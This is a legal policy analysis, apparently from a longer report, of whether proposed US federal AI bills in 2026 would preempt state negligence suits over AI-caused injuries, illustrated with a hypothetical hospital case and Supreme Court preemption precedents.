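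Federal law can block a state lawsuit even when the federal statute contains a saving clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag relied on a clause under which complying with federal safety standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court agreed that the clause protected her claim from express preemption. But it held, by five votes to four, that federal law impliedly preempted the claim, because it conflicted with regulators' deliberate decision to let carmakers choose among several safety devices while phasing in airbags.

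*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is the best precedent for the hospital patients. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way, and she sued the manufacturer over its warnings. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Supreme Court let her keep her award. Congress had never expressly preempted such suits over prescription drugs or given injured patients a federal remedy, which suggested to the Court that Congress expected state courts to compensate them. The Court also gave no weight to the FDA's view that these suits interfered with its work.

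The Trump administration is trying to override state AI laws without Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt some state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order from December 2025 had already set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. Neither the proposed policy statement nor the order is a statute, and after *Wyeth* an agency's opinion that state law obstructs federal law carries little weight on its own.

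### Four federal proposals and the hospital suit

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the **Great American AI Act** on June 4, 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. Development means what a developer does or directs before deployment. State laws of general applicability and state rules on what happens after deployment would remain in force.

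The developer in the hospital case could cite *Cipollone* to argue that a verdict about how it trained its agent regulates development. The patients would have the better argument, because negligence law applies to everyone and so doesn't *specifically* regulate AI. Still, 203 state legislators opposed the draft's three-year freeze in a June letter, warning that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

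Their fear is more realistic for liability statutes written for AI. A state that adopted the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would declare the training of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and a court could easily treat that as a law about development. The patients would then have to sue for negligence instead. California's ban on defendants blaming an AI system's autonomy is harder to classify, because it names AI but applies to companies that use the technology as well as those that build it.

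Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require large frontier developers to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. Generally applicable laws would still apply.

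The patients' suit should survive too, because they complain that the developer left out a $20 million precaution, which isn't a matter of publishing, auditing or reporting. They could probably no longer cite a breach of SB 53 as evidence of carelessness, but they could try to cite a breach of the federal duties instead.

An implied conflict with state liability law is the greater danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A developer that passed could argue, as Honda did, that a jury shouldn't overturn a judgement Congress had left to experts. The patients could answer that the Commerce Department would set only *minimum* requirements for safety protocols,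 so the bill looks more like the drug law in *Wyeth*. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding that passing an assessment doesn't bar a claim for damages and that such claims don't conflict with the act.

If Illinois passed SB 3444, the FRONTIER Act would probably also end that bill's safe harbour, which stops applying once the federal government adopts overlapping requirements. That would restore the patients' ordinary negligence claim.

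Senator Blackburn's draft *Trump America AI Act* is the clearest of the four on this question. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) quotes its main saving clause, which protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", and that includes negligence. The draft would also create federal product liability claims. Some of its provisions would override conflicting state law, but the patients would probably keep their state suit and gain a federal one.

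Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating its own bill, the AEGIS Act, among members of Congress. The bill would let the federal government, only with a judge's agreement, block a model that created an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. It would also override certain state laws, such as those in force in California, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

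Unlike SB 3444's harm threshold, the draft's determines when the government may stop a model, so a developer would not escape liability by reaching it or by staying below it. Only the clause on state laws could threaten the patients' suit. If that clause covers only safety statutes like SB 53, the patients can still sue for negligence. If it bars state "requirements" concerning catastrophic risk and has no saving clause, a court could dismiss their case under *Riegel*. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", which leaves open what should happen to injury claims once such a law exists.

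| Proposal | State law it would displace | Would the patients' negligence suit survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Very probably |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | Probably, unless a court found an implied conflict |
| Blackburn's draft | Mainly state rules that conflict with its provisions | Yes, with a federal claim as well |
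| Anthropic's draft | Certain state laws, such as California's | Probably, if the override covers only safety statutes |

A fifth text could be riskier for the patients. Senate negotiators spent September discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws "governing certain risks posed by AI models", in the words of Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the final wording were that broad, a developer could argue that negligence law governs those risks too. If that argument succeeded, the patients would depend on a federal duty of care that only the government could enforce.

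### The White House and misuse by third parties

In legislative recommendations sent to Congress on March 20, 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws regulating AI development. It also recommended barring states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. States would keep their power to enforce generally applicable laws, including those against fraud.

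This would not protect the developer in the hospital case, because no third party broke the law. It could matter a great deal to people injured by a chemical weapon that a terrorist built with a model's help. Their lawyers would argue that damages compensate victims rather than *penalise* anyone, and that negligence is generally applicable law. The developer would reply that the Supreme Court has treated damages as a way of controlling conduct since *Cipollone*. A bill that copied the White House's wording would leave judges to choose between these readings.

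Under the developer's reading, OpenAI would no longer need to win its argument in the Florida State University cases about criminal use of factual information. The result would resemble Dean Ball's plan without the outside certifiers. It would also be hard to reconcile with the White House's preference for relying on lawsuits rather than new safety rules.

### One national rule or fifty

Developers build frontier models in a few places and sell them nationwide, and one attack using a model could injure people in a dozen states. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in a joint op-ed that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." That argument applies to liability as well as safety rules.

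A single state may also choose badly because it doesn't bear all the consequences. If Rhode Island made developers strictly liable, its residents would collect the damages while customers across the country shared the cost. A state that hoped to attract developers might instead grant them immunity, as Michigan did for drug companies. Congress at least has to consider both the people who would collect damages and the customers who would share the cost.

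Federal expertise is another reason to act nationally. The Commerce Department already has AI safety researchers, and the Great American AI Act draft would give its testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Few states could afford anything similar. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

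At the same event, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned that conflicting state rules are hardest on small companies. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it tax revenue from faster economic growth. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is hardly evidence about injury suits.

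The objection to a patchwork of state laws is stronger for regulation than for liability. If two states require different reports on different dates, a developer has to write both. Different liability rules seldom impose incompatible requirements. Suppose a fifth of the harm in the hospital case would fall in states with strict liability and the rest in states with negligence. A developer that bought the $20 million precaution would expect to pay $4 million a year in the strict liability states and nothing elsewhere, if courts judged its care accurately. It would still release a model worth $35 million a year. The variation would cost it money, including legal fees, but it could release the same model in every state.

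States can also test ideas before Congress commits the whole country to one. California has banned the autonomy defence, Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring annual audits, and Rhode Island's two strict liability bills revealed drafting mistakes that never became law. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" and said of the proposed three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But catastrophes are rare, so states will have few results to learn from. They could learn more about everyday matters, such as whether developers keep better records or insurers offer more cover.

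The most serious objection to broad preemption is that it could leave injured people without compensation. Courts in every state already hear negligence claims, and there is no federal claim to replace them. The FRONTIER Act provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and its summary gives the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general the power to seek them. Those penalties could deter a developer far better than SB 53's do, but they would not compensate the people harmed. If Congress displaced state claims first and promised a compensation law later, people injured in between might get nothing, and the industry would have less reason to agree to the second law.

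Congress could let federal courts hear claims from an AI catastrophe together while keeping state liability rules. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal court can hear all the claims from a nuclear accident, but it generally applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A similar law for AI could let one judge hear all the hospital patients' claims while preserving their rights under state law. It would have to specify which state's law applies when an attack injures people in several states.

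Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Trahan moved in that direction on November 19, when she published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand and federal law would override weaker ones. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised the full bill text later. A floor suits liability well if it is explicit, because a state that adds a claim for victims is plainly more protective. Judges would find it harder to decide whether a state that allowed strict liability but capped the damages was more protective.

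### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* describes congressional preemption as now far less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

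Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when the new Congress meets in January (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). The main one on liability is Trahan's draft CLAIM Act. According to the National Law Review, it would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it, and it would not preempt state law. It resembles the Rhode Island bills, and would give the hospital patients a federal claim in addition to their state ones. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking, also has a Republican sponsor, Josh Hawley, and his support may help it more than the size of the Democratic majority will.

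Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for frontier AI on October 7. She wants federal experts to write enforceable safety standards and independent auditors to confirm that a model meets them before release, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). One of her six principles calls for "Disclosure, Oversight and Consequences", which may or may not include lawsuits by victims. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* criticises her for not addressing the patchwork of state laws. Her approach makes the question of whether to replace state liability rules more pressing, because a model that had passed a mandatory federal audit would look more like the catheter in *Riegel* than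 anything developers release today. A bill based on her framework would therefore need a strong saving clause to preserve injured people's claims under state law.

None of this is close to becoming law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took to suggest that he would not sign new AI rules. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Democrats are 11 short in the Senate and 31 short in the House. The FRONTIER Act, like any other bill, will also lapse with the old Congress if it hasn't passed by early January. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on it in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

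Congress can investigate without the president's signature. House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and in January their committees will be able to issue subpoenas. Documents made public this way could give injured people the facts they need to start a negligence suit.

State governments may act sooner than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships. They took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Fiefia, newly elected to Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill on safety protocols and incident reporting. He withdrew it this year after the White House called it "unfixable".
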